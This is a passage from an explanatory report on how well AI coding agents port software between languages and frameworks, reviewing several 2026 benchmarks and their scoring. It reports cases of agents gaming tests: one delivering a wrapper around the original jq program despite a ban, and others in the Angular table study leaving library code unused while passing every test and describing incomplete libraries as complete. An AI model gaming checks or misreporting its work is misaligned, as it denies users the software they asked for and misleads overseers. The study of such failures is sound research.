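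The first finding is stronger evidence than the second. If recall were the main explanation, agents should have had trouble with programs they did not remember, but they rebuilt several of those. This doesn't show how much memory raised the solve rate, which would require comparing familiar and unfamiliar programs of similar difficulty. The second finding is weaker because the famous programs that leave the most traces in training data also tend to be big. Agents could remember parts of such a program and still fail because there was too much left to build.

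The required languages give some further protection, because an agent that remembers gotree's Go code still has to rewrite it when the task calls for another language. But this is much easier than working out the program from scratch, since the agent would already know its structure and unusual cases. A model that hasn't memorised the code could still benefit from having read tutorials, bug reports and discussions about the program, or from having studied other programs that do the same job.

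A reader who commented on Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) makes a related objection, arguing that most of the programs are collections of standard functions that appear many times in training data and need little overall design, so the tasks break down into small pieces that suit language models. gotree fits this description fairly well, since its 16,000 lines are divided among 40 commands, or about 400 lines each. Pkl fits it less well because it is a programming language, and its parts have to work together on any program a user might write.

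Even if the objection is right, the agent still has to find out what all the pieces should do. Clark doubts that more than a fraction of talented programmers could rebuild a complicated program by running it, and thinks those who could would need many days. The objection does limit how far the results apply to software whose parts depend heavily on one another.

### Why a web application is different

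MirrorCode comes close to meeting the conditions for routine work, with the running program replacing the old code as the specification. In *Import AI 453*, an issue about the April results, Clark (2026) warns that the benchmark covers only programs with a canonical output, meaning one correct answer for each input, and that these are a small part of all software. Most web applications do not have a canonical output.

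The invented shop's product page might show today's date, the number of items in stock and the contents of the visitor's basket. Two visits to the same address would then produce different text even if nothing were wrong. Unlike in MirrorCode, where any difference is an error, someone comparing the old shop with the new one must first decide which differences to ignore, and a careless choice could hide a real fault.

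Trying things out is also much harder with the shop. An agent can run gotree thousands of times with just a command and an input file each time. To learn how the shop handles a refund on a discounted order after 30 days, the agent would have to create the discount, place the order, pay for it, change its date and sign in as staff. It would also need a reason to suspect that the 30-day limit exists. A manual for a command-line program usually lists its commands and options, but a shop's refund rules may appear only in its code.

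Much of what a web application does, such as charging a card, sending an email or reducing the stock count, never appears on the page. Comparing web pages alone could therefore have missed the unsent emails in Panic's port. Permissions are a similar problem, because comparing what ordinary visitors see won't reveal whether the new version refuses the requests it should.

In an ordinary port, though, the agent can read the old source code, which MirrorCode withholds. That makes some ports easier than rebuilding a program from its behaviour, because a refund rule that nobody would find by experiment may be a few plain lines in a file. But an agent may still leave out something that is in the code, as the one that ported the mall software did.

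A team can bring a web application closer to MirrorCode's conditions by running the old and new versions on identical copies of the database, setting both clocks to the same time, replacing the card company with a simulation, and comparing the stored records as well as the pages. An agent could use this set-up much as a MirrorCode agent uses the original program. But someone has to build it first and fill the database with orders that trigger the unusual rules. Otherwise the two versions will match only because the comparison never tests those rules.

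## Why passing almost every test is not a finished migration

SWE Refactor Bench, the August 2026 benchmark by Hong and colleagues, tests whether a port is finished, meaning that the old technology is gone and the program behaves as before. Agents work on its tasks for hours without help, so it measures how often they can finish a port on their own.

### Twenty overdue migrations

Hong and colleagues started from migrations that a maintainer would call overdue, then looked for projects in which that migration was the whole task. The old technology had to be central to a project's design, so that removing it took more than changing a few lines at the top of each file. Other software or users had to depend on the project's behaviour, and the original had to build and run because it would supply the correct answers.

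The 20 projects contain 867,062 lines of code in total and range from a file upload server with 803 lines to the SQLite database with 358,006. Each task changes one of four things.

| What changes | Tasks | Example | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming language | 7 | The compression library zlib, from C to Java | 12 to 30 hours |
| Framework | 7 | The blogging site Conduit, from Vue to React | 6 to 16 hours |
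| Platform the program runs on | 3 | SQLite, from ordinary operating systems to WebAssembly, a format for running programs in isolation | 6 to 10 hours |
| Build tools, which turn source code into a finished package | 3 | Google's data library Gson, from Maven to Gradle | 6 hours |

Eight models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, attempted the tasks. Some ran at several effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it acts. This made 26 configurations, and each attempted every task once, for a total of 520 runs.

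### Three stages and a formula

The first stage is a code audit. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads the old and new source code and answers questions written for each project, such as whether any C remains in the build. It answers each of the 136 questions across the 20 tasks three times, and the majority answer counts. The model must cite evidence for every failure, and a port that fails any question scores zero.

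The second stage has 130,118 recorded checks. Hong and colleagues ran each original program on many inputs and saved the results, which the new version must reproduce exactly. The agent doing the port never sees these checks. One wrong result again means a score of zero.

In the third stage, six other agents, called verifiers, each spend an hour looking for differences that the recorded checks missed. They have the source code of both versions. Five of them search an assigned area, and the sixth can look anywhere. To report a difference, a verifier has to hand in a test that the original passes and the port fails, and the test has to give the same result three times.

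The score for a port is:

Score = *A* × *B* × (0.4 + 0.6 × *s* / 6)

*A* is 1 if the port passes the audit and 0 otherwise. *B* is 1 if it passes every recorded check and 0 otherwise. *s* is the number of verifiers, out of six, that find no difference. A port that fails the audit or misses one check therefore scores 0. A port that passes both the audit and every check scores 0.4, plus 0.1 for each verifier that finds no difference.

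Hong and colleagues give the third stage the larger share of the points because it deals with faults that no fixed set of tests can catch. They award those points in steps because each search that finds no fault adds evidence that the two programs behave identically, though even six such searches don't prove it.

### Where the 520 runs stopped

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Failed the audit and at least one check | 150 |
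| Failed the audit but passed every check | 30 |
| Passed the audit but failed at least one check | 252 |
| Passed the audit and every check, but a verifier found a difference | 60 |
| Passed all three stages | 28 |

Of the 520 runs, 340 passed the audit, 88 of those also passed every check, and 28 of those passed all six verifiers, a success rate of 5.4%. The 28 successes came from seven tasks, and more than half came from two: nine from the 803-line upload server and six from PyCryptodome, a Python cryptography library that had to change its build tools. No run succeeded on the other 13 tasks.

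The stage at which agents failed depended on the kind of migration.

| What changes | Runs | Passed the audit | Also passed every check | Also survived the verifiers | Mean score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build tools | 78 | 63 | 34 | 6 | 31.4 |
| Platform | 78 | 45 | 17 | 4 | 17.2 |
| Framework | 182 | 132 | 25 | 14 | 12.0 |
| Language | 182 | 100 | 12 | 4 | 5.6 |

Changes of language scored worst, because the agent has to rewrite the product's own code and so has many chances to change what the program does. A change of build tools leaves most of that code alone, and 34 ports, more than half of those that passed the audit, also passed every check. But the verifiers found faults in 28 of them. On Gson's move from Maven to Gradle, 13 ports passed every check, and the verifiers found faults in all 13.

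These averages depend heavily on single projects. All six successes with build tools came from PyCryptodome, and all four on a new platform came from QuickJS, a program for running JavaScript. The ranking therefore describes these 20 projects, and Hong and colleagues don't claim that it holds for migrations in general.

Claude Opus 5 had the best result, 47.0 out of 100, at its second-highest effort setting and an average cost of about $75 per task. That score includes partial credit. Five of its 20 ports, or 25%, passed all three stages. Another six reached the verifiers and scored about 0.73 on average, and the other nine scored zero. GPT-5.6 Sol came next with 28.5, followed by Kimi K3 with 19.5. Newer models have come out since August.

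Opus 5's score rose from 20.5 at its lowest effort setting to 47.0 at its best-scoring one, but the average share of checks it passed barely changed, from 92.5% to 92.8%. The score fell to 31.0 at the highest setting, though that drop may be chance because the model attempted each task only once.

### Full marks for an unchanged program

The recorded checks describe what the original program does, so the original passes all of them. The benchmark depends on this, so Hong and colleagues run each original against its own checks and reject the task unless every group of checks passes in full. An agent that returned the project unchanged would therefore get full marks in the second stage. Adding more checks would not prevent this, because each one would also record something the original already does.

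Of the 118 runs that passed every check, 30 failed the audit. Hong and colleagues call this problem "blindness", and it occurred with seven of the eight models. Some of these agents had done real work, though. Five of the 30 runs were ports from C to Rust of cmark, a program that converts Markdown text into web pages. One of these ports, by Opus 5, passed all 4,184 checks and seven of the eight audit questions, and no C remained in the build. It failed the question of whether Rust was the real implementation, because the agent had copied the C program's manual memory handling into "unsafe" Rust, with the same names in the same order. The port therefore gave up the protection against memory errors that Rust's compiler offers.

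Calling such a migration unfinished is more debatable than saying the same of an untouched project. Sumner also kept the old code's structure when moving Bun to Rust and planned to make the Rust more idiomatic later, although only a little of it is unsafe. An owner might accept a literal copy as a first step, but would need to know that the agent had delivered one.

Because the audit relies on a language model's judgement, Hong and colleagues compared the model's verdicts with those of two software engineering researchers who had not worked on the benchmark. The researchers examined 156 ports from six tasks without seeing the model's verdicts, and agreed with it on 140. In 14 of the 16 disagreements, the model was stricter. Twelve of those 14 ports would have failed the recorded checks anyway, so at most two lost points because the model was stricter. On these six tasks, at least, the audit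 does not explain why so few ports succeeded.

*RepoMod-Bench* (2026), another benchmark for translating whole projects, describes an agent that had to translate jq, a command-line tool for processing data, from C to Go. The agent reasoned that a wrapper around the original would be easier and that users might find this "acceptable given the time constraints". It then delivered a Go program that ran the original C program to process the data. The benchmark's instructions forbid such wrappers, which score zero, and state that a partial but genuine translation is worth more than a wrapper that passes every test.

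### A library that nothing uses

An agent can also write all the code itself and still not deliver what the user requested. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) showed this at Microsoft with a much smaller port. The original was a React data table of about 5,800 lines from Microsoft's Fluent UI. Users can sort the table, select rows, resize columns and move between cells with the keyboard.

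The agents had to rebuild it in Angular, another framework for web interfaces, as a library, which is a set of reusable parts that other programmers build into their own applications. The instructions said to build these as standalone parts, "not as monolithic demos".

The researchers checked the result with 222 tests that operate the table in a browser. A library has no page of its own, so the tests need a demo, a small application that displays the table. A passing test doesn't show whether the demo gets its behaviour from the library or from its own code.

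Ma and colleagues used GitHub Copilot's command-line agent with two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. In the first condition, the agents had no access to the tests. In the second, they could run the tests, but the instructions described them as "a development aid, not as the goal". The third condition dropped that warning and loosened some other instructions. The agents never saw the test code, only the tests' names and whether each one passed. Each model made three attempts in each condition, for 18 runs in all.

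| | No access to the tests | Tests, with the warning | Tests, without the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, tests passed of 222 | 165, 177, 189 | 222, 222, 222 | 222, 222, 222 |
| GPT-5.5, tests passed of 222 | 148, 166, 173 | 161, 221, 222 | 221, 221, 222 |
| Runs with part of the library absent or unused | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

The score of 161 came from a GPT-5.5 agent that could have run the tests but never did. In all 11 runs where the agent ran the tests, the result was nearly perfect.

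Ma and colleagues then read the code for sorting, selection, column widths and keyboard navigation. In seven of the 12 runs with access to the tests (five of GPT-5.5's six and two of Claude's), at least one of these features was either missing from the library or present but unused because the demo had its own copy. One GPT-5.5 agent put everything into a single 1,758-line file, with no library, and reported that it had implemented "standalone table primitives, sorting, selection, resizing".

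To confirm that a library feature was unused, the researchers disabled it and reran the tests. A Claude port and a GPT-5.5 port had both passed all 29 tests of column resizing. With the library's resizing code disabled, the Claude port failed 12 of them, while the GPT-5.5 port still passed all 29. A programmer who installed the GPT-5.5 library would get resizing code that no test had run.

Access to the tests did improve the table's behaviour. The six agents without it all built real libraries, but these lacked between 33 and 74 of the tested behaviours. The agents had checked their work with small tests of individual functions, which don't click or drag anything. One decided against testing in a real browser because "the unit tests cover the logic", and its port failed 33 of the 222 tests. In four runs, Claude passed all 222 tests and the demo did use the library, so an agent can achieve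 both. Even in those runs, it left out the packaging file it had always written when it had no access to the tests.

It isn't clear whether the agents knew they were leaving the libraries incomplete. One GPT-5.5 agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which suggests a deliberate choice. But the agents' final messages describe complete libraries, as though the agents had not noticed what was missing.

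Ma and colleagues present their study of one component and two agents as evidence that the problem exists, and they leave open how common it is. The comparison with the first condition is also uneven, because the agents in that condition built no demo for the tests to use. The researchers wrote demos that called each library, so no library could go unused. One of the six libraries lacked code for moving between cells with the arrow keys, yet the researchers counted that feature as sound.

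### The last one percent

In SWE Refactor Bench, most of the 340 ports that passed the audit came close to matching the original, but only 26% passed every recorded check. 91% passed more than half of the checks, 58% passed at least 99%, and 36% passed at least 99.9%. Among all 520 runs, 140 passed between 99% and 100% of the checks, failing a median of 12.5, and 18 failed exactly one.

Passing 99% of checks can leave very different amounts of work, because the number of checks depends on how much of a program's behaviour a script can observe. Conduit has 2,261 lines of code and 21,769 checks. GraphHopper, a route planner, has 94,766 lines and 113 checks. A port of Conduit could fail 217 checks and still pass more than 99%, while a port of GraphHopper would fall below 99% with its second failure.

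Several of the near misses were ports of Conduit from Vue to React. Four different models produced versions that passed 21,768 of the 21,769 checks, but all four failed the same one and scored zero. The Vue version keeps track of the current page in the part of the web address after a # sign, so a visitor who opens the site at `/` ends up at `/#/`. In the four React versions, the visitor stayed at `/`.

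Hong and colleagues say this difference breaks every bookmark and shared link to the site, but it seems more likely that the old links still worked and only the starting address was different. A browser doesn't send the part of an address after the # sign to the server, so code in the page has to read it. A version that ignored it would show the front page for every old link, and should then fail far more than one check, unless the checks reach the other pages only by clicking. Few visitors would notice a different starting address.

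Five models each passed 380 of 381 checks on PyCryptodome. In each case the finished package had an empty description, so its page on PyPI, the public catalogue of Python packages, would be blank. The publisher would want to fix this, but programs that use the library would run as before.

### Differences that no recorded check covered

Verifiers found a difference in 60 of the 88 ports that had passed every check. The median time to find one was 17 minutes.

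One such port was of ChartMuseum, a server that stores software packages. The task is to move it from Gin to chi, both Go frameworks for web servers. Users can upload a package through a web form or send the file on its own, and the server has a separate handler, the code that deals with a request, for each. It chooses between them by reading a line in the request called the content type. For a form, this line contains a name, a semicolon and a "boundary", which is a marker that separates the parts of the form.

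To get the name, the original cuts the line at the first space or semicolon, while the new version cuts only at the semicolon. Both normally give the same name. But if a space comes before the semicolon, the new version keeps it as part of the name. The name then no longer matches the one for forms, and the request goes to the wrong handler.

The person who wrote the checks hadn't known about this detail, which belongs to Gin and can't be found by reading only ChartMuseum's own code. A verifier found a similar detail in a port of go-yaml, a library that reads configuration files, from Go to Zig. Because Go's standard library accepts a comma in place of the decimal point in a time, the original does too, but the Zig version treats such a value as ordinary text.

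The number of ports that pass depends on which models check them for faults. Two of the six verifiers used Opus 5, and they found faults in 55.7% and 53.4% of the ports. The other four used weaker models and found faults in 21.6% to 26.1%. Without the two Opus 5 verifiers, 46 ports would have passed instead of 28. Stronger verifiers would presumably reject some of those 28, so passing this stage does not prove that a port is correct.

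### Whether a perfect score is too much to ask

A port that fails a single check gets no credit, as with gotree in MirrorCode. This seems too strict, especially when the failure is a blank description. Ports made under human direction also have faults, and the checks may be unreasonable. Ma and colleagues cite a 2026 audit of 168 AI benchmarks that found critical problems, and removing them substantially changed the model rankings.

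Hong and colleagues reply that each task asks for a drop-in replacement, a version that users can swap for the old one without changing anything else. A library that gives a wrong answer once in a thousand calls doesn't qualify, because some other program depends on that answer. They also argue that the checks agents most often failed last, including those for Conduit and PyCryptodome, reveal faults that would cause trouble in real use, and that the original software passes all of these checks.

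The last argument shows that the checks describe the original correctly, but not that a version built on the new technology can pass them, and Hong and colleagues supply no worked solutions. The runs show that it is possible for 13 of the 20 tasks, because at least one port for each passed both the audit and every check. Nobody has shown this for the other seven.

The argument about drop-in replacements is strongest for libraries such as zlib, which other people's programs call in ways the maintainers can't foresee. It is weaker for a website like Conduit, whose owner could look at the one difference and accept it, much as Bun's team accepted a change in how deeply nested a file could be.

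The formula also treats a single difference inconsistently. The port of ChartMuseum that mishandles a space still scores at least 0.4 because a verifier found the fault, while a port of Conduit with a different starting address scores zero because a recorded check found it. Hong and colleagues justify the gradual scoring of the third stage on the grounds that a search that finds no fault is weak evidence. But a search that does find one produces a repeatable test, which is evidence as strong as a failed check.

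The strict rule tests whether the owner could switch to the new version without further work. Measuring how much work is left takes a different kind of score.

### How supervised ports differ

In the ports that Anthropic describes, Sumner and Krieger designed a process for the agents and corrected them along the way. The agents in SWE Refactor Bench had no such help, and no inherited test suite like Bun's. They had the original program but none of the recorded checks, so they had to work out for themselves which inputs to compare. The six agents that were given no tests in the experiment by Ma and colleagues were in a similar position, and the tests they chose missed much of what the table does.

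Access to tests isn't enough, though, because it also led agents to neglect the library. The reviewing agents in Anthropic's process do much the same job as the benchmark's verifiers, but other agents then repair the problems they find, whereas the benchmark only lowers the port's score. Given the failing tests, agents could probably have repaired many of the 60 ports in which verifiers found a difference, but Hong and colleagues did not try this.

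People running a port can also start again, as Krieger did twice, while each run in SWE Refactor Bench had to succeed the first time. Bun is about 12 times the size of the average project in the benchmark, but its port cost about 2,200 times as much as the average run by the best configuration. Some of that gap comes from the kind of work, since changing build tools or platforms leaves most of the code in place.

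Even with all this support, the Bun port might not have received full marks, because verifiers could well have found some of its 19 regressions.

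## Why business logic fails when a web application is moved

In the invented online shop, the agent passes every test of pages and data access but only 60% of the tests of business logic. It is reasonable to expect a similar gap in real ports, because a business rule can depend on things that the old source code omits or doesn't explain. But the May 2026 results from SCARFBENCH, the benchmark of ports between Java frameworks, do not show this gap. Most of its ports failed before their business logic could be tested, because they did not build, did not start, or could not be reached by the tests.

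### Behaviour with no line in the source

A framework does a lot of work that the programmer never writes. Suppose a shop runs on Spring and its owner wants to move it to Jakarta EE, another Java framework. The Spring code that adds an item to the basket might begin like this:

```java
Basket add(@RequestParam int quantity)
```

The natural translation for Jakarta EE is:

```java
Basket add(@QueryParam("quantity") int quantity)
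```

The Spring line and the Jakarta EE line both take the quantity from the web address and convert it from text to a whole number. If the address contains no quantity, Spring rejects the request, while Jakarta EE uses zero. If the quantity is the word "two", Spring returns error 400 (bad request) and Jakarta EE returns error 404 (not found). No line in either program sets out this behaviour, so an agent comparing the two would find nothing missing.

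The format of an error message often comes from the framework too. Spring Boot, the usual way to run Spring, answers another program's failed request with a short block of structured data. A phone app may depend on that block, although nothing in the shop's own code produces it. After a port, the same error might arrive as a web page that the app can't interpret. The failures that Pavuluri and colleagues describe include replies in the wrong format and requests that the new framework rejected because it checks them differently.

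Mistakes with transactions can cost money. A transaction is a group of database changes that either all take effect or all fail. This Jakarta EE code records a refund and returns the goods to stock:

```java
@Stateless
public class Refunds {
    public void refund(Order order) {
        payments.recordRefund(order);
        stock.putBack(order);
    }
}
```

The label `@Stateless` makes every public method a transaction, so if `putBack` crashes, the refund record disappears too. The closest label in Spring, `@Service`, does not do this. A port that swaps one for the other handles every successful refund correctly, but leaves a refund without returned stock whenever `putBack` fails. To prevent this, the agent has to add `@Transactional`, a label with no counterpart in the old code. A test would catch the omission only if it made `putBack` fail on purpose. IBM, which helped create SCARFBENCH,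 lists both transaction boundaries and business logic among the things a migration must preserve.

Code that looks the same can also behave differently in another programming language. PHP rounds -2.5 to -3, while TypeScript's `Math.round` gives -2. If the invented shop stored refunds as negative amounts, a line-by-line port would round some of them differently. A similar difference between languages caused Bun's `assert` regression, and one between frameworks broke ChartMuseum's port from Gin to chi.

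### Rules spread over several places

Suppose that the shop accepts refunds for 30 days. The PHP code might contain only the comparison:

```php
if ($order->ageInDays() <= $settings['refund_days']) {
    refund($order);
}
```

The number 30 is in a settings file. The database may add a limit of its own, in the definition of the refunds table:

```sql
amount DECIMAL(8,2) CHECK (amount <= 500)
```

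Suppose a shop's database has a check that rejects any refund above 500, and staff have learned to send those cases to a manager. Someone who reads only the shop's PHP code would not find this limit. If an AI agent rewrites the application in TypeScript and creates new tables to suit the new code, but leaves out the check, the new shop will pay refunds of any size. Stored records can also contain rules, which is one reason moving old data is hard.

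Settings need interpretation because one file can serve many purposes. DayTrader, a stock-trading application in SCARFBENCH, has a Spring settings file that covers the server, the database, the messaging system and the application's own options. Pavuluri and colleagues warn against converting such a file line by line. The agent has to work out what each setting does and find its equivalent in the new framework, which may be code.

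An agent can also easily take a value from the wrong place. *Bank-World* (2026), an October benchmark of agents doing banking work, includes a loan whose rate appears on the screen as 7.40%, although a signed amendment had changed it to 6.90%. A model called Sol used the rate on the screen in an estimate and failed that task in all eight attempts. Sol was not porting software, but an agent that copies a default price from the code and misses a later change in the settings makes the same mistake.

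Agents may not look for the other places. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR found that models tended to assume they already knew how to do a task. Given a guide to an unfamiliar programming interface, they typically guessed the commands and opened the guide only after an error. Those models are long out of date, but the habit would be especially harmful in a port, because leaving out a refund limit causes no error that would prompt an agent to check.

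### Rules nobody wrote down

Some rules exist only as a regularity in what the old system does. The shop might look up a product's discount like this:

```sql
SELECT discount FROM offers WHERE product_id = 7 LIMIT 1
```

If two offers apply to product 7, the query returns one of them without specifying which. Suppose the old database has always happened to return the older offer, and staff tell customers that the older offer counts. A different database may return the newer one, so the agent could copy the query perfectly and still change the price. Comparing the two shops would reveal the change only if the comparison included a product with two offers.

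Old bugs can become rules in the same way. Suppose the shop calculates 10% tax on each line of an invoice and rounds each result to the nearest cent:

```php
$tax += round($line->price * 0.10, 2);
```

On three items at 1.25 each, rounding each item separately gives 0.13 three times, or 0.39 in total. The accountant had asked for a single rounding at the end, which gives 0.38. But business customers have since set up their own bookkeeping to expect 0.39, so an agent that corrects the mistake will produce invoices that no longer match their records.

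SCARFBENCH deliberately requires ports to preserve some leftovers of the old technology. Certain Jakarta EE pages have addresses ending in `.xhtml`, and a port must keep those endings even though the new framework doesn't need them. Some ports failed because they served `/index` where the tests requested `/index.xhtml`. Similarly, the ports of Conduit from Vue to React that changed the site's starting address lost all their points as a result.

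### Questions only a person can answer

An agent can copy some rules without difficulty and still not know whether they belong in the new system:

```php
if ($customer->id < 20000) { $shipping = 0; }
```

An online shop's code might contain a line that gives free delivery to the first 20,000 customers, identified by customer number. The company may have promised this to customers of a shop it once bought, or the line may be left over from a promotion that ended years ago. The code is the same in both cases. Copying the line is the safer choice in a port, but the copy won't work correctly if the new shop gives customers new numbers. The agent would then need to know which people the line was meant for, and only someone in the company could tell it.

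In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR measured how much this kind of knowledge matters for ordinary programming. It compared the maintainers of one of its own projects with skilled outside contractors on a handful of real tasks from that project. The maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster on the tasks where both groups were timed. One task, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor more than an hour and a half. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 never completed it in 30 attempts. METR's impression was that the contractors often lacked knowledge of the tools, whereas the models knew the tools but struggled with the wider context of the project. Current models would probably do better, but the maintainers' advantage came partly from knowledge that was not in the instructions.

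Benchmarks mostly exclude this difficulty by design. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are self-contained and well specified, while most real work draws on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge or familiarity with the code. SCARFBENCH gives some of its agents a guide that tells them not to ask questions unless files are missing or unreadable, so the benchmark can't show whether an agent would realise it should ask about the free-delivery line.

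### Few tests where the rules are dense

One SCARFBENCH scenario for DayTrader gives the full business rule for a customer's purchase of 100 shares. The application must create an order, charge a $24.95 fee, subtract the price of the shares plus the fee from the customer's balance, and add the shares to the customer's holdings.

The automatic test for this scenario checks almost none of that. It enters a quantity of 10, presses the Buy button and looks for the word "order", "buy" or "confirmation" on the resulting page. A port that charged no fee, or charged it twice, would pass. The test for the version in Quarkus, the third framework in the benchmark, also accepts the word "error", so a port could refuse the purchase and still pass. If the Buy button is missing, the test skips that step and searches the page anyway.

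Experts wrote both the scenario and the test, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the gap between them. Checking for a word takes one line of code, but checking the balance means reading it before and after the purchase, finding the share price and calculating the expected balance, and the price may change in between.

Having agents write the missing tests is only a partial solution. In Scale AI's *SWE Atlas is Complete*, agents had to add tests for important behaviour to real projects, and the top scores were in the mid-40s. The biggest problem was tests that looked thorough but also passed on broken code. Anthropic advises running the tests against a deliberately broken copy, which would expose many of these if the copy has errors in business logic, such as the refund rule, as well as in the page layout.

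### What SCARFBENCH tested

Expert Java developers wrote each of the benchmark's 34 applications in all three frameworks. Moving each application from every framework to each of the other two gives the 204 tasks. All the experts' versions pass their tests, so each task is possible. The agents never see the tests, which total 1,331.

Of the 34 applications, 29 are small and concentrate on one layer, or part, of a business application. The other five combine the layers.

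| Layer | Applications | Examples | Tests of the Jakarta EE versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business domain | 5 | Shopping cart, currency converter | 70 |
| Dependency injection (the framework supplies each part of the program with the other parts it needs) | 7 | Bill payment, number-guessing game | 73 |
| Infrastructure | 5 | Background jobs, timers | 39 |
| Persistence (storing data) | 3 | Address book, orders | 46 |
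| Presentation (pages and other replies) | 9 | File upload, chat | 92 |
| Whole applications | 5 | Cargo tracking, stock trading, veterinary clinic | 162 |

Pavuluri and colleagues tested five agents: Claude Code with Opus 4.6, OpenCode with GLM-5.1, Codex with GPT-5.4, Qwen CLI with Qwen 3.5 and Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each agent attempted each task once with a single long instruction and once with "skills", written guides to moving between that task's two frameworks.

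Gemini CLI did best on the small applications, passing 15.3% of tests, and Claude Code did best on the whole applications, passing 12.2%. Both agents had the skills. Only one of the 204 tasks produced a port that passed all its tests.

According to the paper's main table, 87% of Claude Code's whole-application ports compiled and 40% started. The 87% figure is doubtful because the paper's compile rates for each porting direction average 63%. The start rates do average 40%.

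The paper says that difficulty varies between layers, but it gives scores only by direction and by application size. A score for the business-domain layer would reveal little about business rules anyway. *Scarf Benchmark* (Krishna, McGinn and Pavuluri, 2026), the page that accompanies the data, says this layer covers three kinds of Enterprise JavaBeans, a type of Jakarta EE component. Its five applications are a cart, a currency converter, a page counter and two services that return greetings. Each has between 540 and 820 lines, including settings and build files, and none has anything like a refund policy.

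### Where the ports failed

Experts examined a number of failed ports and drew up 13 categories of failure. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 then each sorted all the failed ports into these categories, and the experts settled their disagreements. The percentages below are shares of the failures within each stage, so the four build categories add up to about 100%.

| Stage | Kind of failure | Claude Code, whole applications | Range across the five agents, small applications |
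|---|---|---|---|
| Build | Library unavailable | 35% | 27–79% |
| Build | Code rejected by the compiler | 9% | 1–48% |
| Build | Wrong project layout | 26% | 4–9% |
| Build | Build plugin missing or crashing | 30% | 16–23% |
| Start | File or package missing | 28% | 14–40% |
| Start | Wrong settings or general start-up error | 6% | 22–50% |
| Start | Another service unreachable, or start too slow | 17% | 4–40% |
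| Start | Crash before the application was ready | 11% | 4–21% |
| Start | Parts, classes or database not connected | 38% | 4–17% |
| Tests | Page or address missing | 41% | 15–37% |
| Tests | Server error | 6% | 0–10% |
| Tests | Wrong content | 35% | 19–25% |
| Tests | Application unreachable, test timed out or reply unreadable | 18% | 33–62% |

Of the 13 categories, "wrong content" is the most likely to include broken business rules, though it also includes framework problems such as the wrong error code. It accounts for about a quarter or less of test-stage failures on the small applications. Claude Code's share on whole applications is higher, at 35%, but the benchmark has only 30 whole-application tasks.

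For every agent, the most common or second most common test failure on small applications was that the tests could not reach the application or read its reply. Often the cause was the port, the numbered channel on which a web server listens for requests. Some agents copied port 9080 from the old server's settings, while the tests connected to 8080. An application with this mistake fails all its tests, even if its business logic is correct.

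### Rules or plumbing

Claude Code passed 12% of the tests on whole applications. Of the 88% it failed, about 60 percentage points came from applications that never started and about 28 from applications that started and then misbehaved. Gemini CLI was better at getting small applications to start. It lost about 39 points to applications that never started and 46 to those that started and then misbehaved. Even the applications that started failed roughly 70% to 75% of their tests. These figures are rough because they treat every application as having the same number of tests.

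The clearest evidence comes from moving the same applications to different frameworks. The small Spring applications passed 49% of the tests after Gemini CLI moved them to Quarkus, but only 2% after it moved them to Jakarta EE. When Claude Code moved the whole applications, the figures were 50% and 8%. The business rules were identical in both moves, so they can't account for most of the difference. Across all the agents, 57% of attempts to move an application to Jakarta EE failed to compile, compared with 13% and 28% for the other two targets.

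Gemini CLI's results with the skills support the same explanation. The skills cover how libraries, settings and code patterns correspond between frameworks, but contain nothing about any application's business rules. With them, the share of Gemini CLI's small applications that started rose from 7% to 61%, and the share of tests passed from 2% to 15%. However, Claude Code's pass rate on the small applications fell from 12% to 7% with the skills.

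SCARFBENCH therefore shows that these agents failed mostly at building, configuring and connecting the application. It does not show that business logic is easy, because refund errors cannot appear in a port that never starts, and the DayTrader test would miss a wrong fee even in a port that ran. The result also depends on the scoring, which gives zero to an agent that translates every rule correctly but names one unavailable library.

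The mall software is only one system, but it is better evidence that business rules get lost in a move, because an engineer checked its port against a list of the old code's rules. If agents get better at building and starting applications, errors in untested rules should make up a larger share of the errors that remain.

Newer models seem to be better at ports, although the evidence comes from a different benchmark. Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026) asks models to rewrite working programs in another language. At the end of October, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 69.83%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 68.17% and GPT-6 Astra with 67.74%. Sonnet 5.5 took 3 hours 20 minutes per task on average and cost about $46. These scores are not directly comparable with SCARFBENCH's, because changing language is a different task from changing framework, and a single accuracy figure doesn't separate faults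 in business rules from faults in plumbing.

### Payment rules that are fully written down

Testing agents on a task with every rule written down can help show whether they fail mainly because they don't find the rules or also because they struggle to apply many at once. They should do well in the first case and still make mistakes in the second.

*The latest AI scaling graph*, an essay by Marcus and Ernest Davis, describes one such task, published by METR. The agent has to write functions that process payments without counting any twice. Payments arrive out of order, from different time zones and in different currencies. Two records can refer to the same payment even though their times and amounts differ, so the program has to match them using rules about time differences and currency conversions that may take several steps. The specification is 3,000 words long and includes many unusual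 cases. Human experts take an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes to complete the task.

In a hypothetical example of how the rules interact, one record is for 100 euros at 23:50 in Berlin and another is for 108 dollars at 17:52 in New York on the same day. The records are two minutes apart, but a program that compares the clock times finds a gap of almost six hours and treats them as two payments. Whether they match also depends on the exchange rate, the difference the rules allow and, if there is no direct rate, the order in which the program converts the currencies. A mistake in any of these steps can charge a customer twice or make a real payment disappear.

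How well models do on this task is unclear. Marcus gives no model's score, and METR's time horizons combine results from more than a hundred tasks, which may not include this one. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) describes a set of tasks that take people between one second and 16 hours, and the payment task takes longer. In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

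The newest models can follow explicit rules about money in a simpler setting. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), published in November, tests whether agents making purchases can calculate correctly, keep to a budget and resist dishonest requests. Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each completed 79 of the 80 tasks without a money error. Weaker models often paid twice. Duplicate payment was the main fault in 55 of the 175 failed runs across all 12 configurations.

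These results don't establish how the same models would do on METR's task. An agent making a purchase can consider just that payment, but an agent writing a payment system has to decide in advance how the program will handle payments the agent will never see. Porting the shop's refund rules requires the same kind of advance decisions.

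## Why moving old data is harder than moving code

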